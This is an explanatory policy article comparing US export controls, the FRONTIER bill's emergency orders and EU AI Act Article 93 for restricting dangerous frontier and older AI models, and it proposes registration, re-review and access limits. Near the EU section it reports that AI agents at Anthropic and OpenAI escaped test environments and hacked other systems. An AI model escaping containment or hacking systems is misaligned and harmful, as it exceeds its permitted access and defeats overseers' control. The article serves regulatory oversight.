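Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. That would be especially damaging for older models, because a regulator depends on developers and their partners to report weaknesses found after release. They will be slower to report them if a report can lead to a product being taken off the market the same evening.

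### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER bill

Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, the two Republicans who signed the June letter, later sponsored the FRONTIER bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The US House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

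The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too immediate. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request and show that the evidence supported the order.

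A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the current facts. The Secretary would have to publish the order, with redactions if necessary. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

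The bill has no cut-off date for models, so Section 8 would apply to a frontier model of any age. An order could be limited to certain users, uses or safeguards, which would have allowed a narrower response in June. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But Section 8 would not apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which include many older models.

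The bill would have changed the Fable 5 case less than its supporters might expect. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, but the actual suspension ended by 1 July, before the deadline for deciding a hearing. In that time, the courts could have reviewed a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. However, Anthropic would have received the preliminary reasons and a description of any corrective action that could end the danger, and Congress would have received the order by 15 June.

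The bill also has weaknesses. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so a Secretary could skip this step by never publishing any. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could try to avoid that section by citing another reason, such as espionage. It is also unclear how the bill would treat Anthropic's main argument. Help with making a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from another released model is public. But a separate exclusion for public information does not cover information available only from other AI models, which suggests that such help would not count as public.

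State governments could still act on their own. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Emergency shutdowns are not on that list, so the power that California's expert panel proposed might survive. A developer that won its case against a federal order could then still face a state order.

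According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has similar powers under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

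Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this deadline probably does not protect a dangerous model from action before then, because Article 93 allows measures against systemic risk, and recalls, even when the provider has not broken a duty.

| | US export controls, June 2026 | FRONTIER bill, Section 8 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Withdrawn, but the department could impose them again | In committee | In force |
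| Ground | Risk of foreign military or intelligence use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Systemic risk or breach of a duty |
| Hearing | None | Before the order if time allows, or within 30 days of a request | Before the decision, unless urgent |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
| Older models | Any age | Any age, above 10^26 operations | Uncertain until August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |

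The European procedure gives the provider a hearing and access to the EU courts, but unlike the American bill it sets no end date for a restriction. The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Neither investigation would settle the legal position of older models, since the incidents are recent.

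### Options for older models

Emergency powers are useful only once somebody knows that a model is dangerous. A regulator needs routine measures to find such models among those already in use, and few of these measures work equally well for hosted and open-weight models.

| Measure | Model on the developer's own servers | Model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Works | Works for the original model and for hosting companies, but not for private copies |
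| Re-review by risk tier | Works, and can lead to repairs | Can only warn people |
| Re-review after a trigger | Works if the developer must report changes and incidents | Misses changes that users make in private |
| Expiry date | Works | Fails for copies already downloaded |
| Limits on access | Works | Fails, except at hosting companies |
| Withdrawal | Works within hours | Fails, except at hosting companies |

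Registration is the easiest measure and should come first. The registry in the FRONTIER bill would list developers, but a regulator also needs to know which of their models are still in use, when each was last tested, what tools it has and whether its weights are public. A developer could supply this in a few pages.

The regulator could then sort the models by risk. Those near the frontier, with many users or powerful tools, would get a full set of tests within six months of release. For older hosted models, the regulator could run current automated tests and check that the developer had added its latest filters. If newer open-weight models had overtaken a model, it would need no further tests for misuse, but it might still need testing if hospitals or utilities relied on it.

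Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. This comparison is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. Using it to decide whether a model is safe enough to stay on sale would repeat the mistake of American medical device law, because every model could pass by resembling others that nobody had reviewed. If several older models share a dangerous ability, the regulator should examine them together.

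Some events should lead to a re-review whatever a model's tier. The FRONTIER bill handles this well for the largest developers. If a developer's outside assessor concludes that new information or new abilities have invalidated its earlier findings, it must report this within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The government could also demand a new assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. These duties apply regardless of when the developer released the model.

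An expiry date on permission to offer a model puts the burden on the developer, who might have to submit new test results after 12 months or retire the model. Expiry would do little about misuse, since open-weight models catch up in less time than that, but it would catch forgotten models inside other companies' products. The main drawback is for customers who have to replace a model that works well, though they could plan for this if the developer had to announce the date at launch.

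Limits on access are usually better than withdrawal because they let most people keep using the model. If an older model failed a test, a regulator could require a division like the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and withdraw the model only if the developer could not make the limits work.

For an open-weight model, the review before release matters most, and it should cover what others could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes such a review of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Before releasing it, OpenAI researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Such results go out of date as training methods improve.

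Governments can still use the months before open-weight models catch up. If a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software today, then in about six months criminals may have a free model that can do the same. The June executive order set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can find such flaws and distribute fixes. Tests of a released model can show which kinds of flaw it finds most easily, so companies know what to fix first.
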